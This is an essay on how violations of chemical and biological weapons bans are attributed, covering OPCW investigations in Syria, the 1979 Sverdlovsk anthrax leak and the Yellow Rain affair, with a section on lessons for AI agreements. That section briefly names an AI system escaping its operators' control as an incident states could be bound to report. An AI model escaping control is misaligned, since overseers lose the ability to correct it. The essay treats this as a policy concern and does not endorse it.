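# Attributing violations of chemical and biological weapons bans, and lessons for AI agreements

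## What attribution involves and who is asked to do it

In arms control, attribution means establishing who is responsible for breaking a ban. Establishing that the ban was broken is a separate task. In January 2026, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty body in The Hague, reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine at the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people. The OPCW (2026) found that the helicopter had flown from Hama Airbase under the control of the Tiger Forces, a government unit then fighting to halt an opposition advance.

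The finding came more than nine years after the attack. The government in power at the time gave investigators nothing concrete to support its account, and they first got free access to the country after that government fell in December 2024. This is close to normal. States that break weapons bans usually deny it, and investigators have to work around them, so much depends on the powers that the treaties give.

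### Three treaties and what they let anyone investigate

The oldest of the three treaties is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, whose parties promise not to use poison gas or "bacteriological methods of warfare" in war. It belongs to the laws of war and, as Zanders (2025) points out in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, it did not in itself stop states from acquiring or stockpiling such weapons. It had 146 parties in April 2025. The text, which the International Committee of the Red Cross reproduces as *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925), is barely a page long and contains nothing about investigation. United Nations resolutions in the 1980s, separate from the treaty, gave the UN Secretary-General the power to investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks when a member state asks. This is now known as the Secretary-General's Mechanism.

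The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is much broader, banning the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), states worried about a breach can consult one another or ask the Security Council to investigate, and every party has agreed to cooperate if the Council does. A complaint to the Council should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity", in the treaty's words as quoted in a United Nations (2004) background paper, so the accuser needs evidence before anyone has the authority to investigate. Any of the five permanent members can then veto an investigation. Russia has used both procedures, over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations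 and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) treats that episode as a disinformation campaign, a reminder that false accusers can use complaint procedures too.

Negotiations on a binding protocol to strengthen the convention began in the 1990s and stopped in 2001. States are trying again in a working group whose last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026. Progress is slow. In August, delegates were still arguing over the agenda for further talks on verification, including whether any result could be legally binding, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

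The 1993 *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which the OPCW administers, has the broadest ban and by far the strongest powers. It forbids states to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, to make military preparations for using them, or to help anyone else do these things. It defines the weapons largely by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine held for treating water is therefore legal, but it becomes a chemical weapon if someone drops a cylinder of it from a helicopter to poison people.

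OPCW inspectors visit declared sites, and one state can demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice. A separate part of the treaty, *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, covers suspected attacks and gives the investigating team strong powers on paper. The team has a right of access to any area the attack could have affected, and to hospitals and refugee camps. It may interview victims, witnesses and doctors, and attend autopsies where appropriate. If the team has not set out within 24 hours of a request, the Director-General must explain the delay. The final report is due 30 days after the team returns to base.

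This part of the treaty contains very little about the perpetrator. The team's report must include any information it comes across that might identify the origin of a weapon, such as an impurity in a sample. This part does not set up a body to name a perpetrator.

Syria had not joined the convention when reports of chemical attacks began in late 2012, so the OPCW had no authority to act. The first international team to look specifically at chemical weapons went to Syria under the Secretary-General's Mechanism instead. Over the following years, states and international organisations created a series of other bodies. *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria* (Becker-Jakob, 2019) sets out their mandates side by side, and comparing them is the clearest way to see who is asked to do what.

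| Body | Active | Task | Could it name perpetrators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission of Inquiry (UN Human Rights Council) | from 2011 | Human rights violations of every kind, chemical attacks among them | Yes, where possible |
| Secretary-General's Mechanism (UN) | 2013 | Whether anyone had used chemical weapons | No |
| Fact-Finding Mission (OPCW) | from 2014 | Whether anyone had used toxic chemicals for hostile purposes | No |
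| Joint Investigative Mechanism (UN and OPCW) | 2015–2017 | Who was involved in attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed or thought likely | Yes |
| International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (UN) | from 2016 | Evidence and case files for criminal courts | It prepares cases; courts decide them |
| Investigation and Identification Team (OPCW) | from 2019 | Who was behind attacks on which the Joint Investigative Mechanism had not reported | Yes |

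The Investigation and Identification Team made the Kafr Zeita finding. The Fact-Finding Mission had reported on the same attack four years earlier but did not identify who carried it out, because its mandate did not extend to attribution.

### Five questions that people run together

When people ask whether someone has "proved" an accusation, they may be asking any of five questions: whether something happened, whether it was a violation, who physically did it, which state or armed group is responsible, or what should follow.

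An investigator can be confident that an attack happened without being able to identify the attacker. In March 2019, the Commission of Inquiry published a list of 37 chemical attacks in Syria that met its standard of proof. It held the Syrian government responsible for 32 of them, as Becker-Jakob reports, and could not identify the attacker in the other five.

When someone has used a weapon, establishing what happened usually comes close to proving a violation, since few innocent explanations fit a gas cylinder dropped from the air. Secret development is much harder to prove from the facts alone, because whether the work is legal depends on its purpose. A laboratory that grows a dangerous pathogen may be working on a vaccine, and both the biological and chemical weapons treaties allow protective work. Everyone may therefore agree on what the laboratory did and still disagree about whether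 it was legal.

Identifying the person or unit that carried out an attack does not settle who else is responsible. The Kafr Zeita investigators identified the aircraft type, the base and the controlling unit, and they had information that such an attack would need orders. They could not establish with the certainty they required who ordered this one. They still held that responsibility "always also rests with the higher authority", even where that authority has delegated the decision. A state can also be indirectly responsible, for instance if it fails to investigate or punish chemical weapons use on its own territory.

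Under the convention, the response to an attribution is a political decision. The OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, considers the findings and can ask the offending state to remedy the violation. If the state refuses, the full conference of members can suspend its rights under the convention, recommend collective measures, or take the case to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The strategist Fred Iklé raised the problem of how to respond to a detected violation in a 1961 article, "After detection—what?", and Anthony (2020), in *Strengthening Global Regimes*, considered it still unresolved almost sixty years later. In July 2020 the Council accepted the key findings of the Investigation and Identification Team's first report and concluded that Syria had failed to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons.

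That sequence explains why the Kafr Zeita report names a state's air force as the source of a banned weapon but also states that its investigators have no authority to make a final finding of non-compliance or assign criminal responsibility. The OPCW distinguishes factual findings, which connect conduct to a person or entity, such as which unit flew a helicopter, from legal findings, which concern whether the conduct was wrongful and what liability follows. A fact-finding body makes only the first kind. The convention leaves judgements of compliance to the member states, and courts decide guilt.

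There are decent reasons for the split. The investigators cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence, so they depend on what governments and witnesses choose to give. No accused person appears before them with a lawyer. They also want their files to be usable in a later trial, which is easier if they have not already acted as judge. But the convention forbids the use of chemical weapons "under any circumstances", so once investigators have shown that a state's air force dropped one, there is little law left for others to decide. Accused governments know this, and they dispute the factual finding.

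### How certain an investigator has to be

"Reasonable grounds" is a legal term for a fairly modest standard of proof. A standard of proof is the degree of certainty that a body must reach before it states a conclusion, and lawyers rank the common ones roughly from low to high.

Reasonable suspicion is the lowest standard of proof and is typically enough to open an inquiry. The next is reasonable grounds to believe, for which the OPCW team requires "a sufficient and reliable body of information". Other explanations may remain possible at this level. The balance of probabilities, the ordinary standard of civil courts in many countries, means more likely than not. Clear and convincing evidence is stricter, and some courts require it when the allegation is especially serious. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction, is the highest. Only the balance of probabilities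 translates neatly into a number (over 50%), and the lower standards are hard to tell apart in practice.

Judges at the International Criminal Court can issue an arrest warrant if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a suspect committed a crime, but to convict they need proof beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, also requires strong proof of grave charges. When Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide, the court required evidence that was "fully conclusive". A state named by a fact-finding body can therefore truthfully reply that no court has convicted it.

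The "reasonable grounds" standard is a minimum, so readers have to look at the evidence itself to judge how strong a case is. At Kafr Zeita, for example, the investigators reported that they could find no other plausible explanation for the evidence as a whole, which is more than the standard requires.

### How a sample becomes evidence

Much of that evidence is physical, such as soil or metal fragments, and it proves nothing until someone can show where it came from and that nobody has tampered with it. The OPCW has the most developed procedure in the field for doing this.

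Attribution begins with collecting evidence. In an ordinary inspection, the host state's representatives usually take the samples, at the inspectors' request and in their presence, and the state may keep a portion of each. In an investigation of alleged use, the team has the right to collect whatever it considers necessary, including munition fragments, soil, blood and urine. It also takes control samples from neighbouring areas, because a suspicious compound that is also found there may be part of the local background.

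The next step is to maintain the chain of custody, the unbroken record of who held an item from collection to analysis. Each sample has a code, a description and a numbered tamper-proof seal. Staff at the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands check these against the record, then split the sample into fresh containers. They pack the splits with positive controls, which contain a known substance, and negative controls, which do not. They analyse the controls before anything leaves the building. If a laboratory later misses the substance in a positive control, its method is too weak to rely on, and if it reports a chemical in a negative control, it has a contamination problem.

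The split samples then go to at least two outside laboratories, as the convention requires whenever analysis takes place off site. Each laboratory checks the seals again, keeps its own custody record and analyses its samples separately, so that an error by one should show up as a disagreement between their results.

Only laboratories designated by the OPCW may do this work. To qualify, a laboratory needs outside accreditation, must have entered at least three of the last five OPCW proficiency tests, and must have scored three As, or two As and a B, in its three most recent. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries as of March, including four that are temporarily suspended and cannot receive real samples. China, Russia and the United States have two each, and Iran has one. A government that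 dislikes a result cannot easily dismiss the system as foreign, because its own chemists may well belong to it. It can still object that the OPCW does not disclose which laboratories worked on a given case. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, a public guide to the network, says this confidentiality protects the laboratories' independence, but outsiders have to take the choice of laboratory on trust.

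These precautions cover only the time after the OPCW takes possession. OPCW inspectors received the Kafr Zeita cylinder in April 2017, six months after the attack, and the investigators finished without examining the site. They had to rely on photographs, video, forensic tests and witnesses to show that the cylinder in storage was the one that had fallen. Laboratory work can identify a chemical and sometimes suggest where it was made, but it cannot identify the helicopter crew.

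### What an agreement on AI could contain

How much of this would carry over to artificial intelligence depends on what an agreement forbids. Three terms need defining first. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model, counted in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A training run is the process that produces a model, often over weeks or months on many chips. It produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them like any other file.

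The simplest agreement to limit training could forbid any run above a fixed amount of compute, or allow one only under agreed conditions. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already uses such a threshold, 10^25 operations, to trigger extra duties. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention's test of purpose, a compute limit leaves little to argue about once investigators know the size of a run. It is harder to find out that the run took place, since, unlike a chemical attack, it may leave no victims or crater.

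An agreement could instead limit deployment or use, for example by banning AI systems from certain military roles or from attacks on another country's power grid. That is closer to a ban on using a weapon, because a violation is an event, probably with a victim who wants it investigated. But model weights can be copied, so the company that trained a model may have no connection to the group that used it. This makes responsibility harder to establish than it is for an air force and its helicopters.

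Finally, governments or companies could accept a duty to report serious incidents, such as the theft of model weights or a system escaping its operators' control. To establish a violation, an investigator would have to show that the incident happened and that the government or company knew about it but failed to report it.

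## Sverdlovsk, 1979: an anthrax outbreak and a hidden weapons programme

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock. People usually catch it by handling or eating infected animals, but they can also catch it by inhaling its spores, a dormant form of the bacterium. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had worked on it as a weapon. Most victims lived or worked south of Compound 19, a military microbiology institute inside the city.

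The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for four years when the outbreak began. Outside scientists took another fifteen years to show where the spores had come from, and they got into the city only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### The accusation and the Soviet reply

Rumours of a germ accident reached a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt in October 1979. By early 1980 the paper was reporting an explosion at a military site and a thousand deaths. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from spring 1979. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

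In mid-March 1980, while the convention's parties were holding their first review conference in Geneva, the US embassy in Moscow asked the Soviet foreign ministry what had happened. The ministry answered within days that anthrax had broken out naturally among livestock and that people had eaten meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. By then, leaks from the White House had turned the question into a public accusation. Meselson (1988) recalled in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that some thought this ruined any chance of settling the matter quietly.

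Article V of the convention required states to consult one another, but in 1980 there was no working procedure for doing so. An accuser could not call a meeting or demand a visit. Moscow maintained that the outbreak was a domestic health matter outside this duty, and it kept Sverdlovsk closed to foreigners. Washington never used Article VI to take the matter to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation.

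The United States had to press the charge itself, on evidence that it mostly kept secret. In its *Intelligence Assessment*, the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee rejected every other explanation it considered, including a badly run vaccine programme. It put a "high probability" on an active weapons programme at the site, but the State Department dissented.

### Why the tainted-meat story was plausible

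In 1980 the CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He had good reasons for finding it unconvincing.

Anthrax was common in the region, with 35 recorded outbreaks between 1956 and 1968. Infected sausage had probably killed 27 people in the city of Yaroslavl in 1927. Doctors can hardly tell inhaled from eaten anthrax by a living patient's symptoms. The timing also seemed wrong for a leak, because doctors then believed that inhaled anthrax appears within two to six days, but people in Sverdlovsk kept falling ill for about six weeks.

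American analysts explained the timing by proposing that some people had inhaled the spores and others had later eaten meat from cattle contaminated by the same cloud. Meselson pointed out that the intelligence reports, mostly second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors, contained no evidence of intestinal anthrax. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The same intelligence agencies were also accusing Soviet allies of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia, on evidence that was being discredited.

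In 1986 Meselson persuaded Soviet officials to let him meet the physicians who had handled the outbreak. In April 1988 three senior Soviet medical officials presented their account to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge. They described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 of the skin, with 64 deaths. They showed autopsy photographs of bleeding intestines and reported that the lungs were not inflamed. They also said that investigators had found contaminated meat in patients' refrigerators, and that a Soviet journal had already described the trial of two people for selling such meat. Meselson judged the account plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

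He was wrong, although he had also been asking for a proper on-site investigation. The Soviet physicians had chosen what to show, and nobody abroad could check it against a list of victims or visit the victims' homes. An outside expert could therefore test only whether the Soviet account was medically possible, which it was.

### What the bodies showed

The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two of the pathologists who performed the autopsies, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept notes and preserved tissue. In March 1993, they and two colleagues published their findings, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported this result to a wider readership.

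In all 42 cases, the pathologists found bleeding and dead tissue in the lymph nodes in the middle of the chest. These nodes drain the lungs and are where inhaled spores first take hold. The Soviet photographs showed real intestinal bleeding, but it came later, as bacteria spread through the blood. These findings ruled out contaminated meat as the cause of those deaths, but they did not show where the spores had come from.

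### How a map located the source

Meselson's team visited the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) documents 66 deaths and 11 survivors. To identify the dead, the team started from an official list of 68 names that the Russian government was using to compensate families, and checked it against gravestones, autopsy notes and surviving hospital lists. They dropped three names because re-examined tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their families, to establish where each person had been before falling ill.

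The true toll may be higher. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a recent review, reports that some witnesses put it at about 105. But Meselson's team thought the official list might include most or all of the dead, and their method did not depend on a complete count.

The team then mapped where patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April, placing workers at their workplaces and pensioners and night workers at home. It knew the home and work addresses of 66 of the 77 patients (by coincidence, the same number as the deaths). Of these, 57 were placed in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked elsewhere but lived inside the strip. The remaining six included a truck driver, a pipe layer and a telephone worker, whose jobs could easily have taken them there.

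The evidence for the date came from five men who neither lived nor worked in the area but had attended army reserve classes at Compound 32, a base next to Compound 19. Relatives and friends said that the course began on the morning of Monday 2 April and that the men went home each evening. One family's diary notes confirmed the starting date. If the reservists caught anthrax at the base, they did so during the day, on that Monday or later. The first patient with a known date of onset fell ill on Wednesday 4 April.

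That left a window of about two days, during which the airport had recorded the weather every three hours. For most of Monday, the wind blew along the strip from Compound 19 towards the southern suburbs. It did not blow that way again before the first illnesses, and fewer than 2% of readings for the rest of April showed wind from that direction.

The locations of the livestock deaths counted against the Soviet account, although their timing had been one of the better arguments for it, since veterinarians had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people. Anthrax had struck animals in six villages south of the city, all on the line of the strip extended into the countryside. The farthest was Abramovo, 50 kilometres from Compound 19, where the first two sheep died on 5 April and no villager fell ill. Contaminated feed could have infected animals in six villages, but it is hard to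 see why those villages would then line up with one another, with the human victims and with Monday's wind.

The team concluded that the spores had escaped from Compound 19 into the air during the day on 2 April. They also answered the main objections, including one from a Russian official who had asked why, if the compound was the source, there were not far more cases right beside it. They explained that a drifting cloud gets wider as it gets thinner, so it reaches more people at lower doses. Between 0.3 and 3 kilometres from the source, the calculated dose along the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40, but the total across its width fell by a factor of only four.

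One day's exposure could also explain six weeks of illness, lasting into May. In experiments on monkeys, spores had survived in the lungs for weeks before causing disease. The Americans had therefore been right about the leak, but wrong to think that infected meat was also needed to explain how long the outbreak lasted. Nobody could explain why no victim was younger than 24, though the team suggested that older people might be more susceptible or that few young people were in the path of the cloud.

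I find no credible alternative to this account. Each piece of evidence is weak alone, and the interviews relied on memories of events 13 years earlier, but the weather readings and gravestones came from people with no stake in the dispute.

### What the laboratory was for

Meselson's team had traced the spores to Compound 19. This did not prove a violation, because the convention permits protective work and officials at the compound maintained that they had been developing a vaccine in 1979. The study left open what the compound had been doing.

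The size of the leak might have helped to settle this, since a vaccine laboratory has little use for large quantities of anthrax. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram had escaped. The range was wide because experts disagreed about how susceptible people are to small doses. American weapons specialists thought even the top figure was absurdly low and argued that pounds had escaped. William Patrick, a veteran of the old US programme, said that he and other experts "hooted" at the estimate.

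Evidence of the installation's purpose came from insiders. Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. As Russian president, he told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that the outbreak had come from an accident at a biological weapons installation, and in May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin had been close to events, and his admission went against his own state's interest. But he released no documents, and within months the head of his own disarmament committee doubted that the military was to blame.

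Defectors gave far more detail. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. He described a secret weapons programme inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation that the Soviet government had set up soon after signing the convention. Biopreparat's first deputy chief, Kanatjan Alibekov, left for the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. He told the PBS documentary series Frontline that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and that the leak occurred because workers forgot to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

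Parts of this testimony could be checked, which mattered because defectors can exaggerate and their hosts have reasons to believe them. Alibek had worked at Stepnogorsk, a plant in Kazakhstan that took over anthrax production after the accident. An American team visited it in 1995, after Kazakhstan became independent. Wampler and Blanton give its estimated capacity as 300 tons of spores in 220 days, far more than any vaccine programme needs. American accusations in the 1980s had understated the programme, though many scientists had thought them exaggerated.

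Internal Soviet documents obtained by the journalist David Hoffman show that officials chose to continue the concealment even after Pasechnik had begun to talk, according to the History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. A government hiding a programme of this size is most vulnerable to disclosure by its own staff, and a company hiding an AI training run would have the same problem.

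Parts of the Russian military have never accepted the finding. In 1998 General Valentin Yevstigneyev argued that foreign experts had found four strains of anthrax in the victims, too many for one military release. He said his own computer analysis pointed to sabotage. *Biological Subversive Activity in the Urals* (Petrov, Supotnitskiy and Ve, 2001) blamed the outbreak on strains from South Africa and North America.

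Genetic work on the preserved tissue has not supported claims of foreign sabotage. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* (2008) placed the dominant strain in a group found across Europe and Asia, which fitted claims that the Soviet weapons strain had come from a rodent caught in the Russian city of Kirov in the 1950s. In *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (2016), Sahl, Pearson and colleagues sequenced bacteria from two victims. They found close relatives among Asian vaccine strains, one of them Russian, and no sign of genetic engineering. A natural strain would be expected from either a local cow or a local weapons plant, so the genome makes foreign sabotage less likely, but investigators could not have used it to identify Compound 19 without the map.

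### The visits agreed in 1992

Yeltsin's admissions led to the most ambitious attempt so far to check a biological weapons programme by agreement. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to let one another visit non-military biological sites at any time. Visitors could take samples, interview staff and make recordings. Reciprocal visits to military sites would follow once the three governments had agreed on rules.

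British and American teams visited Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams then went to sites in the United States and Britain, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The governments never agreed on rules for visiting military sites. Russia insisted on equal treatment, although it alone had just admitted to running a large illegal programme. The talks had gradually ended by the later 1990s, and Western inspectors never entered Compound 19.

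Reciprocity had made the deal acceptable to Moscow, but it also turned an investigation of one state into a negotiation among three. UN inspectors in Iraq during the same years did not face this problem because the Security Council had imposed the inspections on a defeated country.

### Two complaints under the convention

In 1986, after Sverdlovsk, the parties agreed on a procedure for Article V that let any of them call a consultative meeting. Cuba was the first to call one, in 1997. It accused the United States of attacking its crops with *Thrips palmi*, a small insect that feeds on vegetables.

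In October 1996, the crew of a Cuban airliner saw an American government crop-spraying plane, flying with the Cuban authorities' approval, release a mist over Cuba. About two months later, the insect turned up on farms in Matanzas province, below the plane's route. The United States answered that the pilot had only made smoke to show the airliner where he was.

A British ambassador, Ian Soutar, chaired a three-day meeting of delegates in Geneva in August 1997. The delegates heard from Cuba and the United States and invited written comments, but they had no investigators to send. Most of the governments that commented saw no link between the flight and the insects, which had already been spreading through the Caribbean. Soutar reported in December that the subject's technical complexity and the passage of time had made a definitive conclusion impossible, so the United States was never formally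 cleared.

Russia used the procedure in 2022, some months after invading Ukraine, alleging that American-funded laboratories there were doing military biological work. Ukraine and the United States replied that the laboratories worked on public health and disease surveillance. The consultative meeting, held that September (CBW Events, 2022), ended without agreement.

In October, Russia became the first state to lodge a complaint under Article VI. It asked the Security Council to set up a commission of its own 15 members to investigate. On 2 November, Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even if no country had a veto.

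Russia had failed to persuade the members with no direct stake. The need to persuade such members gives some protection against a baseless complaint, but a well-founded complaint would also fail if the accused held a veto, as the Soviet Union did in 1980.

### Where the talks stand

The talks on a binding protocol stopped in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, the United States argued that the protocol would not catch violators, would let them claim compliance, and would expose the secrets of biotechnology firms and defence laboratories.

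The current working group, which the parties created in 2022, has a mandate to develop measures "including possible legally-binding measures", according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). It decides by consensus. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least informally, according to CBW Events. That figure overstates the progress, because agreement on individual paragraphs lapses if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia have raised most of the recent objections, but the United States questioned the words "legally binding" in August. States also remain far apart on controls over the transfer of biological materials and technology, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

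The group has only its five-day December session left. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even if the group agrees on the draft, verification would be left to another working group, open to all parties, rather than to inspectors. The August compromise concerned the subjects that the new group could discuss.

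## Yellow rain, 1981: an accusation the evidence did not settle

On 13 September 1981, in a speech in West Berlin, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using lethal chemical weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. He said the United States had "physical evidence" of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. A sample from the region contained high levels of three mycotoxins, poisons that moulds make. If Haig was right, the attacks were the first military use of toxins and violated both the Geneva Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention.

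Most of the alleged victims were Hmong, a highland people of Laos whom the CIA had recruited to fight the communists during the Vietnam War. After the Americans left in 1975, Laotian and Vietnamese forces attacked Hmong villages, and tens of thousands fled to camps in Thailand. Many described aircraft spraying a yellow liquid that fell like rain. Similar reports came from Cambodia, mainly from Khmer Rouge soldiers fighting the Vietnamese army that had overthrown them. Afghans resisting the Soviet invasion also made similar reports.

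### What the charge rested on

The following March, *Chemical Warfare in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan* (Haig, 1982), a report to Congress, reported 261 attacks and at least 6,504 deaths in Laos, and 124 attacks and 981 deaths in Cambodia. The figures came largely from interviews with refugees and fighters. Analysts had compared these accounts with intelligence on flights and fighting, and found direct and specific support for 28 of the Cambodian attacks. They also had statements from defectors, including a Lao pilot who thought he had fired poison rockets at the Hmong.

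The physical evidence was much thinner. Laboratories had tested about 50 samples for known chemical weapons and found none. Four samples, two from Laos and two from Cambodia, had tested positive for trichothecenes, the family of mycotoxins that Haig had named in Berlin. The report nevertheless said there was "no doubt" that chemical attacks had killed people in all three countries, and that every relevant agency agreed with its conclusions "without qualification".

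American officials already believed the attacks had happened before anyone found a toxin. In 1980 Defence Secretary Harold Brown told a U.S. Senate hearing that a medical team had concluded that chemical agents had been used in Laos. When no known agent turned up, analysts looked for a poison that fit the refugees' symptoms. Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in Army medical intelligence, suggested trichothecenes, and the government began testing for them.

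### One leaf and a speech

When Haig spoke in Berlin, his only physical evidence was one sample of leaf and stem. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987), in *Yellow Rain*, reconstructed its history from declassified papers. In March 1981 a Thai army officer gave some vegetation to an American embassy official. It reportedly came from a part of Cambodia where Khmer Rouge soldiers had fallen ill, but nobody had seen an aircraft spraying or a gas shell landing. An embassy doctor who examined patients attributed their illness to malaria or other natural disease, and possibly battle fatigue. A note sent with the sample recorded mould growing on it, which weakened the evidence because moulds produce these toxins.

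A laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported finding trichothecenes in August. On 31 August the State Department asked Watson's agency to prepare the result for publication. She and others there thought this "ill-advised", because nobody had repeated the test, but they were told the news would come out anyway. Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, advised Haig to keep the result from the press for a few days to secure "the maximum impact". The Army's own laboratory had no method it trusted for detecting trichothecenes until October 1982, thirteen months after the speech.

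Douglas Feith, another Reagan official, later defended going public, arguing that intelligence rarely amounts to courtroom proof and that waiting for such proof would have endangered thousands of people (Tucker 2001, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*). His argument is a good reason to raise an alarm and demand an inspection, which the United States had already done at the UN in 1980, but it does not justify presenting one unrepeated test as physical evidence of a treaty violation.

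### The laboratories that found nothing

Laboratories at the University of Minnesota and Rutgers University eventually reported trichothecenes in six environmental samples and in blood, urine or tissue from 20 people. Government laboratories could not reproduce the results. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that the US Army found no trichothecenes in 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down found none in about 70 samples, Sweden's found none in about 50, and French scientists also found none.

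In one yellow powder from Laos, Minnesota had reported 143 parts per million of a trichothecene called T-2, the highest level in any of its samples. The Army and Porton Down tested portions of the same powder by methods that should have detected a few parts per million, and neither found any.

Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had broken down in storage. A US Navy researcher had found that trichothecenes disappear from a leaf's surface in less than a week. But the Cambodian leaf was about four months old when it went to Minnesota, so rapid decay would make the original positive result harder to explain. Haig had also reported that the toxins persisted long enough to be detected months after an attack.

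The blood results had a similar problem. Army researchers found that in monkeys injected with T-2, the toxin's main breakdown product was a useful sign of poisoning for only about six hours. Most of the refugees from Laos who were tested gave blood weeks after the alleged attacks, so any toxin in it had probably come from somewhere else.

The toxins could have come from the Minnesota laboratory, which had handled substantial amounts of them for years. Traces left on equipment can cause a false positive, and the Army and Porton Down found that they needed new glassware for every test. The toxins could also have come from food, although Haig had said that they were not native to the region. Canadian investigators found them in the blood of five of 270 people in Thailand, none of whom claimed to have been attacked, and in 1987 British scientists found them in Thai crops.

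Good control samples could have helped distinguish between these explanations. Watson dismissed the Canadian samples because they came from soldiers in Bangkok, who ate refrigerated food. Her objection was reasonable, but her government had never established that its controls ate the same food as the alleged victims.

Even the American control results are disputed. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 military intelligence report listing 24 positives among 146 controls. *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, by Katz and Singer, is the most thorough defence of the charge and gives 26 positives among 146 alleged victims and none among the controls. The shared figure of 146 suggests that one account put the same people in the wrong group. If the positives were controls, the blood evidence does not support the charge. The samples no longer exist, so nobody can retest them.

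### Pollen in the yellow spots

American laboratories had been testing the yellow material since 1979 without identifying its main ingredient. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down put some under an ordinary microscope and saw that it was almost entirely pollen. Scientists in several countries later examined at least 100 samples from alleged attacks in Laos and Cambodia, and every one was mostly pollen.

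US officials proposed that the Soviets had added the pollen deliberately, to help the toxins lodge in the body. Watson called it a "very clever, clever mixture". But the dried spots did not tend to turn into the breathable dust that her theory required. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots had the same mix, even on one leaf, which would be very odd for a factory product. The grains were also hollow in the samples that scientists checked for this, as they are after a bee has digested them.

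Thomas Seeley, a bee specialist at Yale, recognised the description as bee droppings. In March 1984 he, Meselson and a Thai colleague watched wild honeybees in Thailand leave their nests together, fly too high to see easily, and drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. Villagers in Jiangsu, China, had also seen yellow showers in 1976, and some had feared poison from aircraft. Chinese scientists traced the showers to bees and found no related illness. Hmong refugees shown bee droppings on leaves often identified them as the poison.

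Bee droppings are harmless, so they cannot explain why anyone fell ill or died, but they show that the refugees had mistaken a natural substance for a weapon. If aircraft had also sprayed enough of another substance to kill whole groups of villagers, it is strange that people who brought out so many samples of the yellow spots brought out none of that substance.

### What witnesses said when asked again

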